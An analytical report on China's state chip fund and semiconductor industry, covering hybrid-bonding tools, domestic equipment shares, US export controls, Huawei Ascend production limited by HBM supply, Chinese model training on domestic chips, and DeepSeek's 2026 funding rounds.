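The height of the solder joints matters more as stacks gain more dies. The HBM4 standard allows a stack to be 775 micrometres high. Suppose the base die takes up 60 micrometres and each solder joint 15. With 16 DRAM dies, the joints take up 240 micrometres, almost a third of the height, and each die can be only about 30 micrometres thick. With 20 dies, each would have to be about 21 micrometres thick, which is extremely hard to handle without breaking. Hybrid bonding adds almost no height, so each die could be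 about 36 micrometres thick even in a stack of 20.

Copper pads can also sit closer together than solder bumps, which merge when they melt if they are too close. Spacing connections 40 micrometres apart fits 625 in a square millimetre, while spacing them 10 micrometres apart fits 10,000, which leaves room for the extra data wires that can make up for slow DRAM.

The drawback is that a speck of dust between two hard, flat surfaces holds them apart over an area far wider than itself and can ruin many connections at once. Manufacturers can bond whole wafers, which is cleaner and faster but bonds bad dies along with good ones. Or they can cut the wafer first and bond only good dies, but cutting makes dust.

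Tuojing Jianke has introduced machines for both methods, according to a September 2025 filing by Piotech. It also sells machines that prepare surfaces, check alignment and remove wafers from their carriers with a laser. It has shipped products to makers of advanced memory, logic chips and image sensors, but Piotech doesn't name them. Some of the memory may well be flash rather than HBM, since YMTC already builds its flash memory by bonding wafers. Other Chinese makers of hybrid bonding tools include MaxWell and King Semi, and the leading foreign suppliers include BESI of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria.

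### How much risk the fund took on Tuojing Jianke

Tuojing Jianke looked risky in 2025. Its revenue was 97 million yuan in 2024 but only 1.1 million in the first half of 2025, when it lost 37 million. Sales at such a small toolmaker can drop from a few machines one year to none the next. The investors still valued it at 2.5 billion yuan before the new money, about 26 times its 2024 revenue, though its net assets were 39 million at the end of March 2025.

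The planned round came to 1.04 billion yuan, but Piotech was to convert 271 million of loans into shares and staff would pay their 100 million later, which left about 669 million in fresh cash. Guotou Jixin agreed to supply up to 450 million of that, or two thirds. It got one of three board seats and protection against dilution if the company later sells shares at a lower price.

Guotou Jixin was evidently not the only investor that wanted a stake in Tuojing Jianke. An existing shareholder planned to sell shares worth about 186 million yuan, at the same valuation, to up to six outside investors. Piotech didn't identify them, so some may have been state funds. Piotech could probably also have funded the subsidiary itself. It disclosed in July that it had raised 4.6 billion yuan in 2026, about ten times the sub-fund's commitment to Tuojing Jianke, by selling new shares at 576.01 yuan each.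 The fund's money may have made Tuojing Jianke grow faster, but the company could probably have raised the money elsewhere.

There is plenty of other money in packaging. Li (2026) reported in *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* that the company had begun building a 10 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for stacked AI and data-centre chips. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose at 20 of the 21 companies in a Chinese index of advanced packaging, and profit rose at 18.

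### The machines China can't buy

The gaps that remain are mostly in the following areas:

- **Extreme-ultraviolet lithography.** Only ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated the right light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.
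- **The better deep-ultraviolet machines.** ASML needs a Dutch licence to export its immersion scanners, which print through a film of water. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese one from a Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng.
- **Some etching and deposition machines.** The hardest jobs include cutting very deep, narrow holes for memory and coating their walls evenly, a few atoms at a time. The US controls of December 2024 cover certain tools for both kinds of work, and Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.
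- **Inspection machines.** These look for defects a few nanometres wide across a whole wafer. The American company KLA dominates the field. A factory without good inspection finds out about a fault weeks later, when it tests the finished chips, so it also takes longer to raise its yield.
- **Servicing.** Advanced tools need regular calibration, software and spare parts. American staff may not support advanced Chinese factories without a licence, so even a machine that a factory bought legally can gradually lose precision.

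The Big Fund can finance Chinese replacements for all of these, but it can't buy the years of use in which foreign toolmakers found and fixed their machines' faults. The gap is smaller for bonding tools, because the foreign industry is still working out how to use hybrid bonding in HBM. This may be the best argument for the Tuojing Jianke deal. TrendForce's *Multi-Billion Boost Powers China's 2025 Chip Equipment Drive* (2025) treats stacking as a possible way around the limits on finer circuits. Stacking only partly avoids those limits, since each die in the stack is still made with the same restricted lithography machines.

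### Domestic tool shares

Estimates of how much equipment Chinese factories buy at home vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| Step | Domestic share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and removing photoresist | about 50% | Analysts' estimates that Reuters reported in December 2025 |
| Etching; thin-film deposition | over 40% each | Chinese trade press, January 2026, no method given |
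| Inspection and measurement | under 10% | Chinese brokers, mostly from machines in published factory tenders |
| Lithography | around 1% | Same |
| Chip-design software | 20% | Estimate by Empyrean's head, Liu Weiping, September 2026, no method given |
| All tools | 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 | Chinese trade press, January 2026, no method given |

A rough check suggests that the overall figures are too high. Five of the largest Chinese toolmakers (NAURA, AMEC, ACM Shanghai, Piotech and Hwatsing) had combined revenue of about 52 billion yuan in 2024. The industry association SEMI put that year's equipment sales in China at US$49.6 billion, or about 357 billion yuan. The five companies' share was about 15%, well below 25%. The check leaves out smaller Chinese makers but includes some revenue from products other than chipmaking tools. It also counts purchases by foreign-owned factories in China,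 which have less reason to buy Chinese tools. The domestic share would be higher if measured by number of machines instead of value, because China still imports the expensive ones.

None of these shares applies to the most advanced lines. A Chinese etcher may work well in a 28-nanometre plant but not be precise enough for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, although Reuters reported that NAURA was testing etching tools there. Chinese machines can also contain foreign pumps, valves and sensors, so a 40% share in etching doesn't mean that 40% of etching could continue without imports.

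The domestic share is probably still rising. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion as AI and memory boom* (Chen, 2026) describes one of the industry's strongest periods of growth in years. Government pressure on buyers may matter as much as the Big Fund's equity. According to Reuters, Chinese authorities have told chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, with exceptions for advanced lines. These purchases give toolmakers revenue and factories in which to improve their machines. Liu expects the Chinese share of design software to reach at least half in three to five years, but he runs the company that would gain most.

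### US listings and the military argument

US authorities have put most of the Big Fund's important companies on restriction lists. The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 and YMTC in December 2022. In December 2024 it added toolmakers and software companies, including NAURA, Piotech and Empyrean. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies, which has included SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. That list restricts the department's purchases and damages a company's reputation, but it doesn't by itself stop American firms from selling to the company. Taiwan added SMIC and Huawei to its own export-control list in June 2025.

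The US gives two kinds of military reason for its export controls. The Commerce Department argues that advanced chips made in China could be used in weapons and military AI. The US also cites particular companies' ties to China's armed forces under Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian industry and the military to share technology.

Sayari makes the second argument about the Big Fund itself. Two shareholders on US military lists, the defence electronics group CETC and the telecoms company China Mobile, owned about 10% of the fund, apparently Phase I. The fund owned shares in at least six companies on such lists, including SMIC. In a newer example from Phase III, a company of the weapons maker Norinco was among the other new shareholders when Guotou Jixin bought into AKM Meadville.

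These links are real but don't show much about what the factories make. A tenth of the shares doesn't give its holder control of a fund in which the Finance Ministry and China Development Bank had a majority, and telecoms companies have civilian reasons to want a secure supply of chips. The argument about the chips is stronger because it doesn't depend on secret ties. A foundry that can make accelerators for a cloud company can also make the far smaller number an army needs.

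SMIC says it serves only civilian and commercial customers and has no relationship with the Chinese military. AMEC, another toolmaker in which Phase I invested, sued the Defense Department in August 2024 over its listing, and the department removed it from the list that December. The case suggests the evidence behind some listings was weak. Beijing rejects the military argument and accuses the US of defining national security too broadly as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. It responded to the December 2024 controls within a day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, and suspended the ban about a year later.

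The US also restricts investment. Americans may not buy shares in certain listed companies, including SMIC. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has also barred them from many private investments in Chinese companies that make advanced chips or chipmaking tools or do advanced packaging, though it generally allows them to buy publicly traded shares. In the Big Fund's early years, by contrast, Intel and the fund both owned shares in VeriSilicon.

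So far the investment limits seem to have hurt much less than the limits on machines. Piotech raised its 4.6 billion yuan more than a year after the US put it on the Entity List, and CXMT raised over ten times as much while on the Pentagon's list. Chinese investors could replace American money almost at once, but Chinese toolmakers still have no equivalent to ASML's best scanners.

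## From financed chips to computing power for Chinese frontier models

Huawei will probably build more than a million Ascend accelerators in 2026, but their combined computing power will probably be less than a twentieth of that of the chips Nvidia builds that year. The main obstacle is memory, not processor dies. Chinese developers now run many of their models on domestic chips, but they have disclosed few large models trained on those chips.

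### Dies, memory and packaging

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory and a place on a packaging line. The scarcest of these sets the output, and faults in assembly reduce it further:

output = assembly yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity)

The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's chip for training models and writing answers, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres and four HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. For 2026 the calculation goes roughly like this:

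1. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that Ascend needs at most 20,000 of SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month. Suppose, cautiously, that it gets 10,000. Each wafer has room for about 140 dies of this size. If only 20% work, one wafer supplies 14 processors, and a year's wafers supply 1.7 million.
2. SemiAnalysis also expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months from wafer to finished accelerator, so about 100,000 of these wafers count towards 2026. With 500 dies per wafer, eight dies per stack and a 25% yield, they make 1.6 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's output and a little more from XMC. That gives it 1.3 million stacks, enough for 330,000 processors.
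3. There is no reliable public figure for packaging capacity, but past output gives a minimum. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 910,000 older Ascends with HBM in late 2024 and 2025, or roughly 700,000 a year.
4. The smallest of the three numbers is 330,000. If 80% of packages survive assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, about 265,000 accelerators remain.

Epoch AI's own model gives 240,000. The calculation above borrows several inputs from that model, so the two results aren't independent. Still, small errors in the inputs wouldn't change the conclusion that HBM is the limit. Die yield would have to fall to about 4% before dies became scarcer than HBM. Packaging is closer to being the limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its old foreign HBM on 430,000 more of its older 910C chips in 2026. Together with the 950DTs, these would need about as much packaging as Huawei has shown it can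 get, so packaging could become the limit once CXMT makes more HBM.

Even 265,000 is probably too high for 2026, since CXMT reportedly began mass production of HBM3E only in November. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites broker research that forecasts Huawei will supply the 950DT in volume around the turn of the year, limited by production capacity rather than demand.

SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Chips started in May therefore reach customers the following January.

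Huawei seems to have avoided the HBM limit with its other 950 chip, the 950PR, which processes prompts. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's "HiBL" memory is closer to LPDDR, the DRAM in phones and laptops, than to HBM. The memory's bandwidth is low, and a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor dies to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei can make far more 950PRs than 950DTs.

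### Ascend's roadmap

The table combines Huawei's plans with figures from Epoch AI, 中财网 and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The last column compares each chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

| Chip | Availability | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB a second | Speed, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | on sale in 2025 | 128 | 3.2 | about 0.8 |
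| 950PR | volume production since early 2026 | 128 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 950DT | end of 2026 | 144, or 96 in a smaller version | 4 | 0.5 |
| 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | 288 | 9.6 | 1 |
| 970 | end of 2028 | not given | 14.4 | about 2 |

The 950 has a lower speed than the 910C partly because its dies are smaller. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably to raise yield now that it depends on SMIC instead of its stock of TSMC dies. The 950 also handles 8-bit numbers, which the 910C doesn't support directly, so in practice the gap can be smaller, or the 950 can even be faster.

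At an event in September 2026, Huawei announced that it had split the Ascend 960 into two chips and brought the training version forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also admitted there that it couldn't supply enough chips.

The 960DT's memory will be hard to get. The chip's specifications match eight 12-layer stacks of HBM3E, each with 36 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes a second. CXMT's first HBM3E probably has too little bandwidth and too few layers, which would explain why Huawei plans to use mainly Korean memory in this chip.

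*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) described one way that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reaches China. A smuggler designs a nearly useless processor and has packagers in Taiwan, South Korea or Southeast Asia attach HBM to it. Workshops in China then remove the memory and discard the processor. US rules restrict HBM sold on its own but judge a finished package by its processor, so HBM attached to a weak processor gets past the controls.

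The 960DT would also provide less computing power per DRAM die. Its eight 12-layer stacks use 96 dies, while the 950DT's four 8-layer stacks use 32. The 960DT is twice as fast but uses three times as many dies, so if the supply of DRAM dies for HBM continues to limit production, switching to it would reduce the total computing power Huawei can produce by a third. Huawei may still prefer the 960DT because large models need the extra memory and fewer chips would have to communicate with each other.

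Huawei plans to start stacking the Ascend's processor dies vertically in 2030, using a method it calls LogicFolding. The method requires hybrid bonding, and Huawei is trying it first on phone chips, which are smaller and run much cooler.

### The September 2026 price rises

The prices below come from Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), which relies on three unnamed people familiar with the matter.

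| Chip | Earlier price, yuan | Price in September 2026, yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 in January | over 110,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 in January | over 80,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | not given | over 250,000, up 20% to 50% in two months |
| Cambricon 690 | not given | not given, up 20% to 30% in two months |

MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar price increases. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had announced no price rise, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, but it didn't deny that its quotes had gone up.

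Memory could account for rises of this size. At the US$4,000 per stack that a Shenzhen broker quoted, four HBM3E stacks would cost US$16,000, or 43% of the 950DT's price of about US$37,000. Huawei presumably pays less for its own memory. But the price of the 950PR also rose by a third, although that chip probably contains no HBM, so a general DRAM shortage and strong demand must have contributed too.

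The higher price makes the 950DT much poorer value than Epoch AI calculated. Epoch AI assumed the 950DT would cost US$20,000, in which case Nvidia's B300 would offer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. With the 950DT at US$37,000, the B300 offers about six times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Huawei can charge so much because most Chinese buyers can't get a B300 at its normal price.

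### Cambricon and the smaller designers

Cambricon doesn't publish its shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* says the reported target of 500,000 chips depends on HBM supply and on how many wafers SMIC can spare from Huawei. Cambricon's 2026 revenue target of 13.5 billion yuan suggests a much lower number. It corresponds to about 170,000 to 225,000 chips if the average accelerator sells for 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, like the 950PR. Selling 500,000 chips for the same revenue would mean an average price of only 27,000 yuan, which is hard to believe for Cambricon's larger chips.

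Cambricon's 690 needs a lot of memory. 观察者网 cites a broker's report that the chip has two dies and 196 gigabytes of HBM3. That is close to the 192 gigabytes in eight ordinary 24-gigabyte stacks, which would be twice as many stacks as in a 950DT. Cambricon also has less bargaining power with CXMT than Huawei does, so it could run short of HBM sooner. The broker says the chip entered mass production in early 2026, but Reuters reported in September that Cambricon hadn't formally launched it.

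Smaller chip designers are gaining orders because of the shortage. Iluvatar CoreX now plans to ship 100,000 chips to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2026, twice as many as it had planned before. Some of them are chips it had meant to use itself. ByteDance still buys more from Huawei and Cambricon.

### Output estimates for 2025 to 2027

| Year | Estimate | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.65 million AI chips from all Chinese makers | Tom's Hardware | Market data on deliveries |
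| 2025 | 800,000 Ascends | Epoch AI | Combines analysts' estimates |
| 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | Bloomberg, 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends | Epoch AI | Adds up the chips that each source of memory allows |
| 2026 | 750,000 950PRs | 中财网 | Broker research on Huawei's target |
| 2027 | Enough Chinese HBM3E for 800,000 accelerators | Morgan Stanley | Forecast of HBM production |

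The figure for all Chinese makers comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, and Bloomberg's comes from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Bloomberg's 1.6 million is a count of dies. The main Ascend chips have two dies each, so this equals about 800,000 accelerators, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for the same year. Bloomberg's sources described a plan made in 2025, when the large 950PR programme may not have been settled.

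Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs made with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's plans. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The estimate is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and those jumps could have other causes.

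Huawei's expected revenue suggests a lower total. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2026 revenue from AI chips at US$12 billion, or about 80 billion yuan. At January prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs alone would bring in about 84 billion yuan, already more than that without the 320,000 950DTs. Huawei may give large customers discounts and keep some chips for its own cloud business, so the estimate doesn't prove that the total is lower. But together with CXMT's late start, it makes about 1.2 million Ascends more plausible for 2026 than 1.5 million.

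For 2027, the same HBM calculation gives a result close to Morgan Stanley's. Based on SemiAnalysis's forecasts for CXMT, about 385,000 HBM wafers would count towards 2027. At a yield of 25%, six stacks per accelerator and an assembly yield of 80%, they would supply enough HBM for about 800,000 accelerators from all Chinese designers. If CXMT reaches a 50% yield early in the year, the number could nearly double, provided packaging keeps up.

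### Computing power compared with Nvidia's

Chip counts make Huawei look much closer to Nvidia than it is. Epoch AI therefore converts each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and the Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so a 950 counts as about half an H100.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia ÷ Huawei |
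|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 0.6 | 3.9 | 7 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 |
| Total from 950DTs with Chinese HBM only | about 0.12 million | 23 million | about 190 |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most about 6% at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. If Huawei builds only the 950PRs and 910Cs in 2026, its total falls to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3%. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei supplies about 80% of Chinese AI computing power, so all Chinese designers together would reach about 5% of Nvidia's output.

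The last row of the table best shows what China's own HBM contributes. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to reach nearly 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about eight times the 2026 level, while Nvidia's output reaches almost 100 million. By then, chip speed will matter nearly as much as memory supply. Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times.

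Comparing chips by peak speed exaggerates the gap when models generate answers, which depends more on memory bandwidth. By memory bandwidth, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output with Chinese HBM at 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. But Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap larger.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes an even wider gap, arguing that if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output. That implies Huawei started below 0.5% of Nvidia's 2027 output, which is plausible only if the figure covers just chips with Chinese HBM or starts from a much earlier year. The article argues for keeping export controls, but its main point doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

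Estimates of how many years Huawei is behind vary too. Epoch AI says three to four years. Tom's Hardware says Chinese data-centre chips lag by five to ten years. That seems too long, since the 910C, which Huawei was selling in 2025, comes fairly close to the H100 of 2022.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Developers can train a model on one type of chip and run it on another. Many reports of a model "on Huawei chips" concern only running it, which is called inference. The table relies on the developers' own statements where available.

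| Developer | Model | Chips for training | Chinese chips for running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | Nvidia H800 | Ascend and others |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Not established | Ascend 950PR and others |
| Zhipu | GLM-Image, an image generator | Ascend | Ascend |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | Not established | Ascend, Cambricon, Moore Threads and others |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Not named in its technical report | Several |
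| iFlytek | Spark X1 | Ascend | Ascend |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend | Ascend |

DeepSeek has been the most open about using Nvidia. According to its December 2024 report, it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek then tried to train a later model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

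DeepSeek said it had optimised V4, released in 2026, for inference on the Ascend 950PR, according to CnTechPost's *China's chip fund in talks to lead DeepSeek funding*. Eight Chinese chipmakers, including Cambricon and Moore Threads, have adapted their products to V4. This is a gain for Chinese chips because serving a popular model takes a lot of computing power every day, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese chips.

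Zhipu, which has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips. Training an image generator is a much smaller test of the chips than training a leading language model. Zhipu described how to run its language model GLM-5 on several Chinese chips, but some press accounts turned this into a claim about training.

Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 doesn't name the chips used for training. The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had begun training smaller models on chips of its own design. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba was also training models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips.

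iFlytek has the clearest record of training on Chinese chips, and the strongest reason to, since the US put it on the Entity List in 2019. It says it trained Spark X1, a reasoning model, entirely on domestic hardware. In early 2025 its chairman said that Ascend had at first reached only about 20% of the efficiency of Nvidia's chips in this kind of training, and that joint work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80%. iFlytek has a commercial interest in the claim, but the low starting point shows how much work the change of chips required.

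Huawei has done the largest well-documented training run on Ascend chips. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 of them at 30% of their peak speed. The language model has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek's V3. Ascend can therefore train a large model, at least when the engineers who designed the chips run the job.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also notes that some developers have started to train on domestic chips. The 950DT may speed this up. 中财网 cites brokers who say that several developers judged from tests that the chip is good enough to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. No one has yet announced a finished model of that size.

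### Why training is harder than inference

Inference is fairly easy to move to new chips. A developer can copy the trained model onto a few accelerators, check its answers, and add more copies as demand grows. If one accelerator fails, the others keep working.

Training a frontier model is a single job that runs on thousands of accelerators and can last for months. After each step, the accelerators exchange results and wait for the slowest one. If one fails, the job usually stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours.

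If each interruption wasted 15 minutes, Meta would have lost about 7% of its time. A developer using Ascend 950s would need twice as many chips for the same peak speed. If each chip also failed twice as often, the job would stop after about every 46 minutes of running time and lose a quarter of its total time. That failure rate is an assumption, but the example shows why a modest difference in reliability matters so much in a large training run.

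Software causes further delays. Nvidia's CUDA, the software through which developers use its chips, has had nearly two decades of corrections from users, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chip software tends to be unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. A numerical error that hardly changes one answer can build up over a million training steps and ruin the model, and engineers may need weeks to find its cause.

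Some problems come from the chips themselves. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers to save time and memory, and the 910C doesn't support these directly. The 950 does, and it can also run programs written in a style closer to CUDA's. So the 950DT should be easier to train on than the chips DeepSeek failed with.

Huawei also tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends, and a new system due at the end of 2026 will join up to 8,192, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. The larger system has about the peak speed of 4,100 H100s, twice what DeepSeek used for V3. But its chips share many of the connections, which may delay data sent between distant chips. Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much speed this loses.

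### Nvidia chips in Chinese laboratories

Nvidia still had just under 60% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that its share has "dropped to zero". That can only refer to new sales over some period, because Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about 96,000 H200s at an assumed US$25,000 each. The chips that Chinese companies bought earlier, such as the H800, also still work.

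ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's supply. Most of it comes from domestic chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Legal purchases and smuggling supply smaller but still substantial amounts.

Renting abroad has been the easiest way for leading Chinese developers to get the newest Nvidia chips for training, so the US rule of November 2026 on remote access could hurt them more than the end of H200 sales. They may keep some access through smaller contracts or providers that ignore the rule. It's too early to tell how well the US can enforce it.

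Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling far-fetched.

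The continued demand for Nvidia's chips is evidence of their quality relative to Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* describes Chinese chips as real competition for inference but not for training, where buyers still go to great lengths to get Nvidia's.

Beijing could add a lot of computing power quickly by allowing more imports. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal about two thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, and they run existing software. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Holding the chips back protects the market for Huawei and Cambricon but leaves Chinese model developers with less computing power.

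### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In April the company was seeking at least US$300 million. According to CnTechPost, the Financial Times reported in May that the Big Fund was in talks to lead the round at a valuation of about US$45 billion. The deal would have been the fund's first publicly known investment in a developer of large language models.

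The Big Fund didn't lead DeepSeek's funding round in June. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 400 billion, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Most other investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, had to accept unusual terms. *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (Sun, 2026), citing foreign press reports, described a partnership that Liang controls, in which investors have no votes at DeepSeek and can't sell for five years.

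The only exception was the National AI Fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up. That was 2% of the round and bought about 0.25% of the company, far too little to outvote Liang. The favourable terms suggest that DeepSeek wanted a state shareholder, or couldn't easily refuse one, for reasons other than money. Big Fund III supplied nearly all of the National AI Fund's capital, so it has an indirect interest in DeepSeek. This may explain the May report, though the Big Fund could have held separate talks that failed.

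DeepSeek's second funding round nearly collapsed in July. The company told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was annoyed by leaks of his remarks to investors, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). In the leaked transcript, which Bloomberg couldn't verify, Liang talked about DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the US.

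DeepSeek resumed the round and closed it in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says the investors include powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found in registration records that the new investors hold 17.3% through one partnership, and reported a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the amount raised, but the reported 105.5 billion yuan is 17.1% of that valuation, which is consistent with the stake.

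Tencent and CATL were the largest investors, with about 10 billion yuan each. State-owned China Mobile invested about 8 billion, eight times what the National AI Fund had invested in June. China Telecom and GigaDevice, the chip designer founded by CXMT's chairman, also invested. With this many willing investors, DeepSeek didn't need the state to bear its equity risk.

DeepSeek raised about 155 billion yuan in the two rounds and wants the money partly for computing capacity. It has been hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which suggests it plans to own more of its hardware. Half of the money would buy 310,000 Ascend 950DTs at 250,000 yuan each, nearly all that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Other Chinese developers want these chips too, so until HBM becomes more plentiful, DeepSeek can afford far more domestic training chips than Huawei can deliver.

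## How much of the progress is due to the Big Fund

The Big Fund probably made a large difference to CXMT's factories and a moderate one to SMIC's advanced plant. It has no known role in Cambricon's own finances. A single percentage for its contribution would mean little, because chipmakers also need machines, engineers and customers, and the fund supplies none of these. It provides a fairly small part of the industry's money in a good year, and mattered most in bad years such as 2023, when few others wanted to invest.

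### The Big Fund beside other money in 2025

State support for Chinese chips is hard to add up because the same money can be counted more than once. Beijing announces policies that provinces then carry out, so researchers often count them twice, according to notes on a talk by the economist Pinelopi Goldberg published by Princeton University (2025). Funds that invest in other funds add to the problem. Shanghai, for example, invests in SMIC South both through its own funds and through its share of Big Fund III.

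The table counts only money that reaches a chipmaker from outside its group, and assigns it to the last investor in the chain. The SMIC South figures cover the 40% of the latest round that was due by the end of 2025. They exclude SMIC's payment into the plant because it only moves money within the group.

| Billion yuan, 2025 | SMIC | CXMT | Cambricon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund III | 5.1 | none known | none known | 5.1 |
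| Shanghai's funds | 6.4 | none known | none known | 6.4 |
| Other buyers of new shares | none known | 6.4 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| Grants | 1.5 | included in profit | included in profit | 1.5 |
| Net profit, without the grants above | 5.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Total | 18.5 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 32.9 |

The Big Fund supplied about 15% of this money, and about 28% of SMIC's. The table has no row for tax relief because net profit already includes it. China exempts some makers of advanced chips from income tax for up to ten years, but this doesn't help a company without profits, such as CXMT, which had no profits until 2025.

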